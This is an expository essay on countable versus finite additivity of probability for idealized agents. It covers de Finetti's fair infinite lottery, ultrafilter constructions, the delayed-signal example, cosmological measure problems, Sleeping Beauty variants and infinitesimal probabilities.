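# Countable and finite additivity in the beliefs of idealized agents

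## What the two rules say and where they differ

If two things cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Almost everyone who represents rational belief by numbers accepts this rule, which extends to any finite list of possibilities, no two of which can both be true. This is finite additivity. Countable additivity applies the same rule to infinite lists, so the probabilities on such a list must add up to the probability that something on it is true. Standard mathematics has required countable additivity since the 1930s, but Bruno de Finetti, an Italian probabilist, and Leonard Savage, an American statistician, held that rational belief has to satisfy only finite additivity.

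The choice between the two rules matters for idealized agents, though not for a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Idealized agents are the imagined reasoners of decision theory and philosophy, who have unlimited memory and a definite degree of belief in every proposition. They have opinions about the whole infinite future, about laws that hold without exception, and about infinitely many rival hypotheses at once. On these subjects, finite additivity allows degrees of belief that countable additivity forbids.

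### Degrees of belief and the two definitions

On the subjective reading, a probability measures how strongly an agent believes something. De Finetti explained this number in terms of betting. An agent whose degree of belief in rain is 0.3 regards 30 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and will buy or sell the ticket at that price. Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, sets out the formal version. A *state* is a full description of how things might be, and $\Omega$ is the set of all states. An *event* is a set of states, and it occurs if the true state belongs to it. "Rain tomorrow" is the set of all states in which it rains tomorrow. The union $A\cup B$ is the event that $A$ or $B$ occurs, and the intersection $A\cap B$ is the event that both do.

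A probability $P$ gives each event a number from 0 to 1, with $P(\Omega)=1$. The conditional probability of $A$ given $B$ is the share of $B$'s probability that falls inside $A$:

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A\cap B)}{P(B)}.$$

The ratio is defined only if $P(B)>0$. An event of probability zero is called a *null event*, and it may still be possible. For example, an idealized dart that hits the board has probability zero of landing on any given point, but it still lands on one of them.

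$P$ is *finitely additive* if, for any two events $A$ and $B$ that exclude each other,

$$P(A\cup B)=P(A)+P(B).$$

Repeating the step covers any finite number of exclusive events. $P$ is *countably additive* if, for every infinite sequence $A_1,A_2,\dots$ of mutually exclusive events,

$$P(A_1\cup A_2\cup\cdots)=P(A_1)+P(A_2)+\cdots.$$

Countable additivity implies finite additivity, since all but finitely many of the $A_n$ may be empty. Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues call a probability *merely finitely additive* if it is finitely but not countably additive (*Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle*, 2023).

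Finite additivity alone guarantees that, for disjoint events $A_1, A_2, \dots$, the infinite sum $P(A_1)+P(A_2)+\cdots$ is at most $P(A_1\cup A_2\cup\cdots)$. For every $n$, the probabilities of $A_1,\dots,A_n$ add up to the probability of their union, which cannot exceed that of the full union. So a probability that is only finitely additive can violate countable additivity only by giving the full union a higher probability than the sum over its parts.

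### Continuity

Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 book gave probability its standard axioms, wrote the infinite rule in a different form. Under his sixth axiom, if each event in a sequence is contained in the one before and no state belongs to all of them, their probabilities must shrink to zero. Given the other axioms, this continuity condition is equivalent to countable additivity, and the proof in each direction takes only a few lines.

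Assume continuity, and let $A$ be the union of exclusive events $A_1,A_2,\dots$. Write $R_n$ for what remains of $A$ after removing the first $n$. Finite additivity gives

$$P(A)=P(A_1)+\cdots+P(A_n)+P(R_n).$$

Any state in $A$ lies in some $A_k$ and so is not in $R_n$ once $n\ge k$. The sets $R_n$ therefore shrink to the empty set, so by continuity $P(R_n)$ tends to zero and the infinite sum equals $P(A)$. For the converse, assume countable additivity and let $B_1\supseteq B_2\supseteq\cdots$ shrink to the empty set. The differences $B_k\setminus B_{k+1}$ are disjoint and their union is $B_1$, so their probabilities sum to $P(B_1)$, which is finite. $P(B_n)$ is the tail of this convergent sum from the $n$th term on, so it tends to zero.

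If there are only finitely many states, a shrinking sequence of events stops shrinking after finitely many steps, so one that shrinks to the empty set reaches it, and continuity holds automatically. The two rules can therefore differ only when there are infinitely many events.

### The fair infinite lottery

The standard example of a difference is a draw from the natural numbers in which every number has the same probability. Philosophers, including Bartha, often call it the de Finetti lottery. The common probability cannot be positive. If each ticket had one chance in a million, for example, finite additivity would give a million and one tickets a total probability above 1. So each ticket has probability zero. Some ticket wins, so the set of all tickets has probability 1. Countable additivity rules the lottery out because it would require $1=0+0+0+\cdots$. Finite additivity permits the lottery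 because it gives every finite set of tickets probability zero but does not determine the probability of an infinite set from the probabilities of its members. The lottery violates continuity, since the events "the winning number is above $n$" all have probability 1, although no number is above every $n$.

Regazzini (2012), in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity*, shows that such a probability exists by building one from frequencies. Let $P_n(A)$ be the share of the first $n$ numbers that belong to $A$. Each $P_n$ is a countably additive probability. As $n$ grows, the share of even numbers approaches one half, the share of multiples of 7 approaches one seventh, and the share of any finite set approaches zero. Taking these limits as the probabilities gives an assignment that is finitely additive but not countably additive.

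For some sets, the share never settles to a limit. Numbers with an odd number of digits make up about 91 percent of the numbers up to 999 but about 9 percent of those up to 9,999, and the share keeps swinging as the range grows. For such sets, Regazzini relies on de Finetti's theorem that an agent with coherent probabilities for some events can extend them coherently to any larger class of events. Probabilities are coherent, roughly, if they expose the agent to no sure loss from finitely many bets. The extension gives these sets probabilities, though in general not unique ones.

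Giving every number probability zero is a weak notion of fairness. Bingham (2010), in *Finite Additivity versus Countable Additivity*, reports how Schirokauer and Kadane ordered three stronger ones. Every probability that matches limiting frequencies stays the same when all numbers shift by one place, and every probability unchanged by this shift gives the multiples of $m$ probability $1/m$. Neither converse holds.

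### Free ultrafilters

A second construction produces much stranger beliefs, and it is the one that most counterexamples in this field use. A *free ultrafilter* on the natural numbers sorts every set of numbers into "large" or "not large" under these conditions:

- The set of all numbers is large, and the empty set is not.
- If two sets are large, so is their overlap.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
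- Of any set and its complement, exactly one is large.
- No finite set is large.

So any set that omits only finitely many numbers is large. Either the set of even numbers or the set of odd numbers is large, but not both, and the conditions do not determine which.

An agent could now give each large set probability 1 and every other set probability 0. These probabilities are finitely additive. Two sets that do not overlap cannot both be large, because their overlap is empty. If one of them is large, so is their union, and its probability is 1 + 0 = 1. If neither is large, both complements are large, so the overlap of the complements is large. That overlap is everything outside the union, so the union is not large, and its probability is 0 + 0 = 0. Countable additivity fails as it did in the lottery, since every single number has probability 0 and all of them together have probability 1. The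 agent is certain of the answer to every question about the drawn number, including whether it is even, what remainder it leaves on division by any other divisor, and, for each particular number, that it was not drawn.

No one can give an explicit example of a free ultrafilter. Its existence follows from the ultrafilter lemma, a weak form of the axiom of choice. The axiom guarantees that certain infinite collections of choices exist but provides no procedure for making them. More generally, Lauwers (2009) proved in *The uniform distributions puzzle* that every finitely additive probability on all sets of natural numbers that assigns probability zero to each number depends on some form of choice.

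The argument starts with an infinite set $A$ with members $n_0<n_1<n_2<\cdots$. The numbers from $n_0$ up to just before $n_1$ are coloured, then those from $n_2$ up to just before $n_3$, and so on. $A$ is heavy if the coloured numbers have probability above one half. Deleting $n_0$ from $A$ swaps the coloured and blank numbers, apart from finitely many whose total probability is zero, so every heavy set has an infinite subset that is not heavy. For the same reason, if the coloured numbers have probability below one half, $A$ has an infinite subset that is heavy. Lauwers handles the case of exactly one half with a different choice of subset. Every infinite set therefore has both heavy and non-heavy infinite subsets, and set theorists call such a classification non-Ramsey. In Robert Solovay's model of set theory, the usual axioms hold without full choice but with dependent choice, which allows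 an infinite series of choices made one after another. Adrian Mathias showed that this model contains no non-Ramsey classification, so in this model no probability for the lottery is defined on all sets of numbers.

The axiom of choice is needed because every set of numbers is required to have a probability. A merely finitely additive probability is easy to describe on a small enough class of events. For example, if the only events are the finite sets and the sets whose complement is finite, giving the finite sets probability 0 and the others probability 1 fully defines a probability that violates countable additivity. For an agent with opinions about all sets, Lauwers concludes that no computer scientist could implement merely finitely additive beliefs.

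### An agent who expects a signal and never predicts it

Ultrafilters also yield an example about the future. Suppose an agent watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, where a 1 is a signal and a 0 is silence. The states are all the infinite binary sequences. A *finite-history event* is one that finitely many observations settle, such as "the third observation is 1". It is a finite union of *cylinders*, where a cylinder is the set of all sequences with a given finite beginning. "A 1 eventually appears" is not a finite-history event, because no finite run of 0s rules it out.

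Let $d_k$ be the sequence with a 1 at step $k$ and 0 everywhere else, and let $z$ be the all-zero sequence. Fix a free ultrafilter on the set of steps. The agent gives an event $A$ probability 1 if the set of $k$ for which $d_k$ is in $A$ belongs to the ultrafilter, and probability 0 otherwise. This probability alone gives the delayed-signal example. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) uses it as one component of a larger construction.

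The event "a 1 comes at some step" contains every $d_k$, so the agent is certain of it. The event "the first 1 comes at step $k$" contains $d_k$ and no other $d_j$. A set containing one number is not large, so this event has probability 0 for every $k$. The event "no 1 has come by step $n$" contains every $d_k$ with $k > n$. Only finitely many numbers are missing, so the agent is certain of this event too, for every $n$. We can compare this agent with a second one that is certain the sequence is $z$.

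| Event | Delayed-signal agent | Agent certain of $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| The observation at step $k$ is 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No 1 by step $n$ | 1 | 1 |
| The next observation is 0, given $n$ zeros so far | 1 | 1 |
| A 1 comes at some step | 1 | 0 |

The agreement in the first three rows extends to every finite-history event. If the first $n$ observations settle an event, then it contains either $z$ and every $d_k$ with $k > n$, or none of these sequences, because they all begin with the same $n$ zeros. Both agents therefore give the same odds on every bet that a finite number of observations can settle. They disagree completely about whether a signal will ever come, and no run of zeros brings them closer. A later section covers this failure of learning.

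The example does not depend on all-or-nothing probabilities. A third agent mixes the delayed-signal probability with a fair coin, giving each weight one half. This agent gives every finite history a positive probability, so probabilities conditional on past observations always exist. The probability that a 1 comes at some step is 1, but the probabilities that the first 1 comes at step 1, step 2, step 3 and so on are $\tfrac14,\tfrac18,\tfrac1{16},\dots$, which add up to only one half. The missing half equals the weight on the delayed-signal component. Khan and colleagues find the same kind of gap in their mixture, where the missing probability equals the weight on the ultrafilter component.

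De Finetti published a related example in 1930. In Regazzini's presentation, a fair infinite lottery first picks a number $n$. The first $n-1$ tosses are independent with probability $p$ of a 1, toss $n$ is a 1, and every later toss is a 0. Since $n$ exceeds any given number with probability 1, every event about finitely many tosses has the same probability as for an ordinary coin of bias $p$. Yet with probability 1 the tosses are eventually all 0s, so the frequency of 1s converges to 0 rather than $p$.

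De Finetti's target was the strong law of large numbers, which Francesco Paolo Cantelli had proved in a finite form. For any margin and any risk, there is a point after which the probability that the frequency strays from $p$ by more than the margin is below that risk over any finite stretch, however long. De Finetti's sequence satisfies this. Concluding that the frequency converges to $p$ with probability 1 requires passing from all finite stretches to the infinite one, and that step uses continuity. One can change what follows toss $n$ so that the frequency swings between 0 and 1 forever, or converges to a random limit with any chosen distribution, without changing any finite prediction.

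### Why finite histories cannot tell the rules apart

In the delayed-signal example, the probabilities of finite-history events are countably additive, as they must be for sequences of 0s and 1s. More generally, if each step has only finitely many possible observations, any finitely additive assignment of probabilities to the finite-history events is also countably additive on them.

The reason is that the union of an infinite list of exclusive, nonempty finite-history events is never a finite-history event. Suppose the events $A_1,A_2,\dots$ did have a finite-history event $A$ as their union, and let $R_n$ again be what remains of $A$ after removing the first $n$. Every $R_n$ contains $A_{n+1}$ and so is nonempty. Since there are finitely many possible first observations and the remainders only shrink, some first observation $x_1$ begins a member of every $R_n$. The same reasoning, applied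 to the sequences that begin with $x_1$, gives a second observation $x_2$, and so on without end.

The resulting infinite sequence $x$ belongs to every $R_n$, because membership in $R_n$ depends on only finitely many observations, and $x$ agrees with some member of $R_n$ on all of them. So $x$ lies in $A$ but in none of the $A_n$, which is impossible because $A$ is their union. Therefore, whenever mutually exclusive finite-history events have a finite-history union, all but finitely many of them are empty, and finite additivity already implies that their probabilities sum to the probability of the union.

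Topologists call the underlying fact the compactness of the space of sequences. Bielas, Kubiś and Walczyńska (2018), in *Homogeneous probability measures on the Cantor set*, derive the result from it in one line and prove that the assignment has exactly one countably additive extension to the *Borel events*. These events are built from finite-history events by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions, and they cover every question raised so far about the long run. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) uses the same compactness argument for language models, which generate text one piece at a time from a finite vocabulary.

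Countable additivity makes the predictions of an agent of this kind about finite stretches determine its view of the infinite future, without further restricting those predictions. If an agent predicts 0 at every step, the only countably additive extension is certainty that no 1 ever comes. Under finite additivity, the agent can give "a 1 comes at some step" any probability $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. A mixture with weight $\lambda$ on the delayed-signal probability and weight $1-\lambda$ on certainty of $z$ does this while making the same predictions.

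The choice of $x_1$ in the argument depends on the observation set being finite. If the first observation can be any natural number, that step fails. An agent who expects a fair infinite lottery at step 1 has merely finitely additive beliefs about histories of length one. Countable additivity can also fail over an infinite set of hypotheses. An agent can spread belief over rival theories $H_1,H_2,\dots$ so that each has probability 0 while their union has probability 1. After evidence eliminates the first million, the union of the rest still has probability 1.

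With a continuum of times, agreement on finite sets of observations constrains even less. Regazzini cites a theorem of Lester Dubins about random functions of time, such as Brownian motion, the standard model of a jittering particle. Under countable additivity, the paths of Brownian motion are continuous but almost surely have no slope at any point. Dubins proved that some finitely additive process has the same joint probabilities as Brownian motion at every finite set of times, even though almost all of its paths are polynomials, which have a slope everywhere.

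### Kolmogorov, de Finetti and Savage

Kolmogorov adopted continuity, his sixth axiom, for convenience. As Seidenfeld and colleagues note, he offered it as an "expedient" for working with infinite classes of events, and thought its empirical meaning almost impossible to explain, since any observable process gives only a finite class. The axiom has proved very useful. Bingham traces how modern probability theory developed on countably additive foundations, and gives a small example of the freedom they allow: if a count follows the Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, one can sum infinitely many terms to find that it is odd with probability $\tfrac12(1-e^{-2\lambda})$. Finite additivity gives the same answer here, because the Poisson probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on already add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a merely finitely additive agent to place elsewhere. Countable additivity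 makes a difference when nothing else guarantees that the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole.

De Finetti came to the opposite view in 1929. According to Regazzini, he was about to derive the distribution of the integral of a random function as a limit of the distributions of approximating sums when he began to doubt whether his conception of probability justified taking the limit. In the exchange with the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet that followed, he insisted that anyone who claims that probability has a property should prove it from a stated account of what probability means. His own account was coherence, which requires that no finite set of bets the agent regards as fair guarantees a loss. He could prove finite additivity from this, but not countable additivity.

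De Finetti also complained, as Seidenfeld and colleagues report, that countable additivity allows a uniform distribution over finitely many cells and over the continuum of points between 0 and 1, and forbids one only over a countable infinity of cells. *Beyond Finite Additivity* (Howson 2024) presents him as rejecting countable additivity as a general rule, though he did not object to countably additive beliefs as such.

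Savage adopted de Finetti's view in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), partly because his theory treats every set of states as an event with a probability. Lebesgue measure, the standard extension of length to complicated sets of real numbers, does not cover all such sets if one accepts the axiom of choice. Savage held that it has no countably additive extension to all of them, though it has a finitely additive one. He concluded that "it is a little better not to assume countable additivity as a postulate" and proposed treating it as a special hypothesis for particular contexts. Liu objects that Savage overstated the mathematics. Whether a countably additive extension to all sets of real numbers exists depends on which further axioms of set theory one adopts, in particular axioms about very large infinities.

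Theorists still have to choose between the two rules. An economics paper, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), assumes countably additive beliefs and acknowledges in a footnote that the only justification is their better technical properties. Finitely additive beliefs, which its early drafts used, would have been "more philosophically satisfying", because the main theorems that motivate representing belief by probability establish only finite additivity.

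## Fair lotteries and infinite worlds: the case for allowing finite additivity

De Finetti's main example in favour of finite additivity was the fair infinite lottery. Suppose an agent knows only that someone has drawn a natural number. It has no reason to think 7 more likely than 7,000,000. De Finetti held that the agent should at least be allowed to give every number the same probability.

Countable additivity, which rules this out, requires the agent's beliefs to be lopsided instead. If ticket $n$ has probability $p_n$ and the $p_n$ sum to 1, then for some finite $N$ the first $N$ tickets have more than 99 percent of the probability, and the infinitely many others share the rest. With $p_n=2^{-n}$, the first seven tickets are enough. With $p_n=1/(n(n+1))$, it takes a hundred. The agent can choose probabilities that make $N$ larger than one trillion, but $N$ must still be finite. In a passage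 quoted in Bartha (2004), *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, de Finetti complained that this puts nearly all the probability on a finite set "perhaps chosen arbitrarily". He thought that axioms of probability should govern how an agent's beliefs fit together and leave open which possibilities the agent favours. Howson (2014), in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation*, finds these reasons compelling but grants that some consequences of rejecting countable additivity are counter-intuitive.

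The argument is only that an agent may rationally treat the tickets alike. De Finetti had no objection to an agent who favours low-numbered tickets, so an opponent has to show that treating all the tickets alike is irrational.

### Early counterexamples

In 1996 the philosopher of science Kevin Kelly raised a similar complaint about scientific laws. An agent watches an endless sequence of 1s and 0s and considers the hypothesis $T$ that every observation will be 1. Let $H_n$ be the hypothesis that the first 0 comes at step $n$. If $T$ is false, exactly one $H_n$ is true, so under countable additivity

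$$P(\text{not }T)=P(H_1)+P(H_2)+\cdots.$$

Nearly all of this sum comes from its first $N$ terms, for some $N$. The agent must therefore believe that if the law has an exception, one will almost certainly appear by step $N$, even though infinitely many steps follow. Kelly regarded this as a substantive bias about the world that mathematical convenience alone could not justify.

In some settings the bias is reasonable. Suppose the observations are tosses of a coin whose chance $p$ of a 0 is unknown, and the agent spreads its belief evenly over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1. Then

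$$P(H_n)=\int_0^1(1-p)^{n-1}p\,dp=\frac{1}{n(n+1)},$$

so the agent is 99 percent sure of seeing a 0 within 99 tosses. Any coin that can land 0 has the same chance of doing so on every toss, and a long delay is correspondingly unlikely. Kelly accepted the bias for independent trials of this kind. He objected to imposing it on an agent who does not know whether the trials are independent.

Bartha answers that the hypotheses $H_n$ are not symmetric even for this agent. $H_{1000}$ requires the first 999 observations to be 1s, while $H_1$ constrains only the first observation. Exchanging two trials does not turn one hypothesis into the other. Symmetry between trials supports only the weaker claim that a 1 at step $m$ is as probable as a 1 at step $n$. If the agent knew that exactly one 0 was coming, the $H_n$ would be like lottery tickets, but it does not know this. For all it knows, the data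 come from a coin, from a secret infinite lottery that marks the winning ticket with a 0, or from someone who writes down 1s forever. Assigning equal probabilities to the $H_n$ amounts to ruling out the coin.

This defeats the attempt to derive equal probabilities from ignorance. It does not show that an agent is irrational to expect an exception but no early one, as in the delayed-signal example. The bias is also useful because it lets an agent become confident of a law from experience, as a later section explains.

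### Replies to the lottery argument

Some critics, including Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, objected that no physical process could pick a natural number without favouring the low ones. Jon Williamson replied in 1999 that this objection concerns physical chance, whereas de Finetti was writing about degrees of belief. Bartha supports the reply by comparing the lottery to a choice between two identical-looking coins, one with a 90 percent chance of heads and the other with a 90 percent chance of tails. An agent that picks one of them should have a degree of belief of one half in heads, even though it knows that neither coin is fair. Similarly, for every mechanism that favours ticket $m$ over ticket $n$, there is another that favours $n$ over $m$ to the same degree.

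However, this averaging does not establish that the tickets are equally probable. If every mechanism has countably additive chances, and the agent's beliefs about which mechanism is at work are also countably additive, then the average is countably additive and cannot be uniform. With such mechanisms, the agent can reach a uniform belief about the tickets only if its beliefs about the mechanisms violate countable additivity. Bartha likewise concludes that the argument moves the dispute from beliefs about tickets to beliefs about mechanisms without settling it.

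Williamson also denied that ignorance compels an agent to treat the tickets alike. For example, an agent guessing a number that someone else has thought of may know nothing about that person and still give most of its belief to numbers short enough for a person to think of. Bartha finds this convincing, but it does not refute de Finetti's argument, because he claimed only that equal treatment is permissible.

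Bartha proposes that the tickets can be equally likely without having probabilities. He compares two propositions directly by a *relative betting quotient*. The quotient of $B$ relative to $A$ is the number $k$ that makes it fair for the agent to receive $k$ dollars if $A$ is true and pay one dollar if $B$ is true. If $A$ and $B$ have probabilities $p$ and $q$, with $p$ above zero, then $k=q/p$.

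The quotient for any two tickets is 1, and the quotient for "an even ticket wins" relative to "some ticket wins" can be one half. But a single ticket has no quotient relative to "some ticket wins". Any positive number is too high, since the total for enough tickets would exceed 1, and zero is too low, since the ticket might win. The ticket therefore has no probability, and countable additivity does not apply to it. These quotients satisfy analogues of the other axioms, including finite additivity. Bartha can keep both the symmetry and the rule that probabilities, where they exist, are countably additive, but the agent no longer has a degree of belief in every proposition or a fair price for a single ticket.

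The physicist E. T. Jaynes rejected the lottery as posed. His rule was to calculate with finite sets and then take a limit, stating how the sets grow. For lotteries with tickets 1 to $N$, this gives the limiting frequencies from the previous section. On Jaynes's view, these limits describe very large lotteries, and there is no separate infinite lottery in which the tickets' zero probabilities would have to add up to 1. The rule avoids the paradox, but it gives no answer until someone chooses a sequence of finite lotteries, and different sequences give different answers.

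### How much symmetry the lottery has

Giving every ticket probability zero does little to determine the probabilities of infinite sets of tickets. Suppose one probability function follows limiting frequencies among the even-numbered tickets alone, and another does the same for the odd-numbered tickets. A mixture with weight 0.99 on the first gives every ticket probability zero but gives the set of even-numbered tickets probability 0.99. Requiring that probabilities stay the same when finitely many tickets are swapped does not rule out this mixture, because such swaps change any set by only finitely many members, whose total probability is zero.

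Shift-invariance, one of the stronger notions of fairness from the previous section, does settle this case. Moving every ticket up one place turns the even numbers into all the odd numbers except 1, so the even numbers and the odd numbers each get probability one half.

Even shift-invariant agents can disagree completely about other sets. Suppose one agent's probability for a set is the limit of the set's share of the numbers with exactly $k$ digits, as $k$ grows through odd values only. (A free ultrafilter settles the cases where the shares have no limit.) A shift moves at most one member of the set into this range and one out of it, so its effect on the share vanishes as $k$ grows, and the agent is shift-invariant. This agent is certain that the winning number has an odd number of digits, while a second agent, who lets $k$ grow through even values, is certain that the number of digits is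 even.

The results also depend on how the tickets are numbered. Bartha discusses an example from the philosopher of science John Norton, which rearranges the tickets as follows:

| Position in the new list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 13 | 4 |

Ticket $2n$ goes to position $4n$. Tickets 1, 5, 9 and so on fill the odd positions, and tickets 3, 7, 11 and so on fill positions 2, 6, 10 and so on. Every ticket appears exactly once. Under the old numbering, the even tickets have probability 1/2. In the new list they occupy every fourth position, so the same reasoning gives them 1/4. The probability for tickets 1, 5, 9 and so on rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

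No finitely additive probability on all sets of tickets can be unchanged by every relabelling. Some relabelling turns the even tickets into the odd ones, so both sets would have probability 1/2. But other relabellings turn the even tickets into 1, 5, 9, … or into 3, 7, 11, …, and these three sets together cover all the tickets without overlapping, so the even tickets would also have probability 1/3. Pruss (2020), in *Label independence and lotteries*, observes that a contradiction follows even if only one set has a probability, provided that both it and its complement are infinite.

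Bartha concludes that only some rearrangements count as symmetries. He proves that shifts and finite swaps can be combined without contradiction, and he treats the order of the tickets as part of the problem. Norton keeps the requirement that relabelling the tickets must not change the chances, and gives up finite additivity as well. *Comparative infinite lottery logic* (2020) reports that Norton gives the same chance to any two sets of tickets that are the same size and whose complements are the same size. The winning number is then as likely to be a multiple of a million as not.

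De Finetti's charge of arbitrariness therefore applies, in a milder form, to his own solution. A finitely additive agent need not favour any ticket, but its probabilities for infinite sets of tickets depend on how the tickets are ordered. The usual order of the natural numbers seems harmless, but many infinite collections have no such order.

### Agents who do not know where they are

Suppose the world contains infinitely many observers with the same experiences, and an agent wonders which of them it is. This is a lottery with observers as tickets. Under countable additivity, there must be some finite group that the agent is at least 99 percent sure it belongs to, though nothing in its experience singles out that group. Finite additivity allows the agent to give each observer probability zero. But if the observers live in a row of numbered rooms, and the even-numbered rooms are blue on the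 outside, the agent still needs a probability that its room is blue. Counting the rooms in numerical order gives 1/2, but counting them in the order they were built gives 1/4 if that order matches the table above.

An agent who lives forever and has lost track of time is better placed than a person with infinitely many exact copies scattered through space, because the agent's moments come in a natural order, while the copies may have no natural order.

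Cosmologists face the same difficulty. According to inflation theory, the early universe expanded extremely fast for a period. In many versions of the theory, this expansion always continues somewhere and keeps producing new regions, called pocket universes. To test such a theory, physicists want to know the probability that an observer sees a universe like ours. Every kind of pocket occurs infinitely often, so the fraction of pockets like ours is infinity divided by infinity. Alan Guth, who proposed inflation, has compared this to asking what fraction of the whole numbers are odd. The fraction is half if the numbers are listed in the usual order, but two thirds if they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …. The problem of choosing how to count is known as the *measure problem*.

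A simple model shows how much can depend on the counting method. Suppose ten times as many pockets form at each step as at the step before, and every pocket contains one early observer, who appears one step after it forms, and one late observer, who appears two steps after it forms. If we count pocket by pocket, half of all observers are late. If we instead count everyone who has appeared by some date, and let that date move into the future, only about one observer in eleven is late. This is because late observers take one step longer to appear, and the number of pockets grows about tenfold in that step, so at any date about ten times as many early observers as late ones have appeared. Each method gives a definite limit, and nothing in the description of the model favours one over the other.

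In *Infinite Lottery Machines*, Norton treats the measure problem as essentially the same as the infinite lottery. In *Eternal Inflation*, Norton (2018) accepts that no unique probability measure exists over the pockets, but thinks some inductive reasoning about them is still possible using a weaker logic than probability. *Comparative infinite lottery logic* objects that Norton's negative results depend on treating chance as a quantity that each set has, and explores a logic that only compares sets as more or less likely. Finite additivity does not solve the cosmologists' problem either, because it allows an agent to treat all pockets alike but also allows every competing way of counting them.

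### Sleeping Beauty and countable additivity

A conflict with countable additivity can also arise when the agent knows that it will wake only finitely many times. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the awakenings feel the same. "Halfers" hold that on waking she should have credence 1/2 in heads. "Thirders" say 1/3, because they regard the three possible awakenings as equally likely and only one of them happens if the coin lands heads.

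In 2010 the philosopher Jacob Ross considered the class of such problems, in which a random process fixes the number of awakenings. Ross thought that most arguments for 1/3 imply the Generalised Thirder Principle, which Weatherson (2013) quotes in *Ross on Sleeping Beauty*. Under this principle, when Beauty first wakes, her degree of belief in each hypothesis about the process should be proportional to the hypothesis's chance multiplied by the number of awakenings it brings. In the original problem the products are $\tfrac12\times1$ for heads and $\tfrac12\times2$ for tails, so her degrees of belief should be 1/3 and 2/3.

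Ross then described a case called Sleeping Beauty in St. Petersburg. For each $n=1,2,3,\dots$, Beauty wakes $2^n$ times with chance $2^{-n}$. Multiplying each hypothesis's chance by its number of awakenings gives $2^{-n}\times2^n=1$, so she should believe all the hypotheses equally, as in a fair infinite lottery. The argument assumes indifference only among the finitely many awakenings within each hypothesis, not among infinitely many things from the outset. Ross kept both principles and concluded that full rationality is impossible in such cases.

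In general, the products add up to the expected number of awakenings. If that number is finite, dividing each product by the total gives countably additive beliefs. If it is infinite, the thirder's rule conflicts with countable additivity. *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* attributes this conflict to infinite expectations rather than to the thirder's rule. Such cases cannot occur in any world with a roughly constant risk of death. They also cause trouble for halfers, as a story about punishment illustrates.

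Suppose each awakening is unpleasant, and two teams have each secretly drawn a number of awakenings by the St. Petersburg process. Beauty has chosen the first team. A judge offers to halve her sentence if she switches to the second, and she accepts, since she knows nothing that distinguishes them. Then the first team reveals its number, and the judge offers to let her return in exchange for quadrupling her halved sentence. The revealed number is finite, while her expectation with the second team is infinite, so she accepts again and serves twice her original sentence.

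The story shows, without relying on the thirder's rule, that infinite expectations can be harmful, but it does not remove the conflict that Ross found. An agent that applies the rule to uncertainty about its own situation still has an infinite expected number of awakenings if it gives the St. Petersburg set-up even one chance in a million. To avoid the conflict, it would have to give the set-up probability zero.

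Weatherson rejects the step from 1/3 to the general principle. He defends two narrower claims: given that this is the first awakening, Beauty should match her beliefs to the chances, and she should do the same given that it is the last. In the original problem, these claims make heads-and-Monday, tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday equally likely, so each gets 1/3. But suppose tails brings three awakenings. The general principle gives heads 1/4, while Weatherson's claims don't fix the probability of the middle awakening. They allow, for example, 1/5 for heads, 1/5 for each of the first and last awakenings under tails, and 2/5 for the middle one. If Beauty assigns low enough probabilities to middle awakenings, she can satisfy countable additivity even in the St. Petersburg case. But she then has to treat some awakenings as likelier than others that feel exactly the same, so she gives up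 the indifference that attracted many people to the thirder's answer.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

A third option is to give each ticket an *infinitesimal* probability, one that is positive but smaller than every positive real number. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2011) develops a theory of this kind, using a number system that extends the real numbers with infinitesimals. In this theory, every set of outcomes has a probability, and only the empty set has probability zero.

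One can build the probabilities for the fair lottery from a free ultrafilter, which determines which sets of positions in a sequence count as large. The probability of a set $A$ is given by the sequence whose $n$th term is the fraction of the first $n$ tickets that are in $A$. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a large set of positions. For a single ticket $i$, the fraction is $1/n$ from $n=i$ onwards, so every ticket has the same probability, $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is an infinite number that measures how many tickets there are. The probability of any set is its size, measured in the same way, divided by $\alpha$.

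Giving each ticket an infinitesimal probability has advantages over giving it zero. Adding a ticket to a set always raises the set's probability, so an agent prefers two tickets to one. The probability of ticket 3, given that the winner is among tickets 1 to 10, is 1/10, whereas with zero probabilities the ratio formula gives 0/0. Benci and colleagues also replace countable additivity with a different rule for infinite sums, under which the probabilities of all the tickets add up to 1.

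But some of the results depend on the choice of ultrafilter. The share of even numbers among the first $n$ is exactly 1/2 when $n$ is even and slightly less when $n$ is odd. The probability of an even ticket is therefore 1/2 if the even positions are large, and $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\alpha}$ otherwise. Benci and colleagues show how to choose the construction so that the multiples of every $k$ have probability exactly $1/k$. Kremer (2014), in *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries*, notes that different ultrafilters always determine different probabilities. For some sets the probabilities differ greatly. For example, the probability that the winning number has an odd number of digits can be infinitely close to 10/11 or to 1/11, depending on the ultrafilter.

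Pruss (2018), in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, argues that the infinitesimal values are underdetermined. If we take any such assignment and double the infinitesimal part of every probability, the result is still finitely additive, gives every possible outcome a positive probability, and differs from the original only by infinitesimals.

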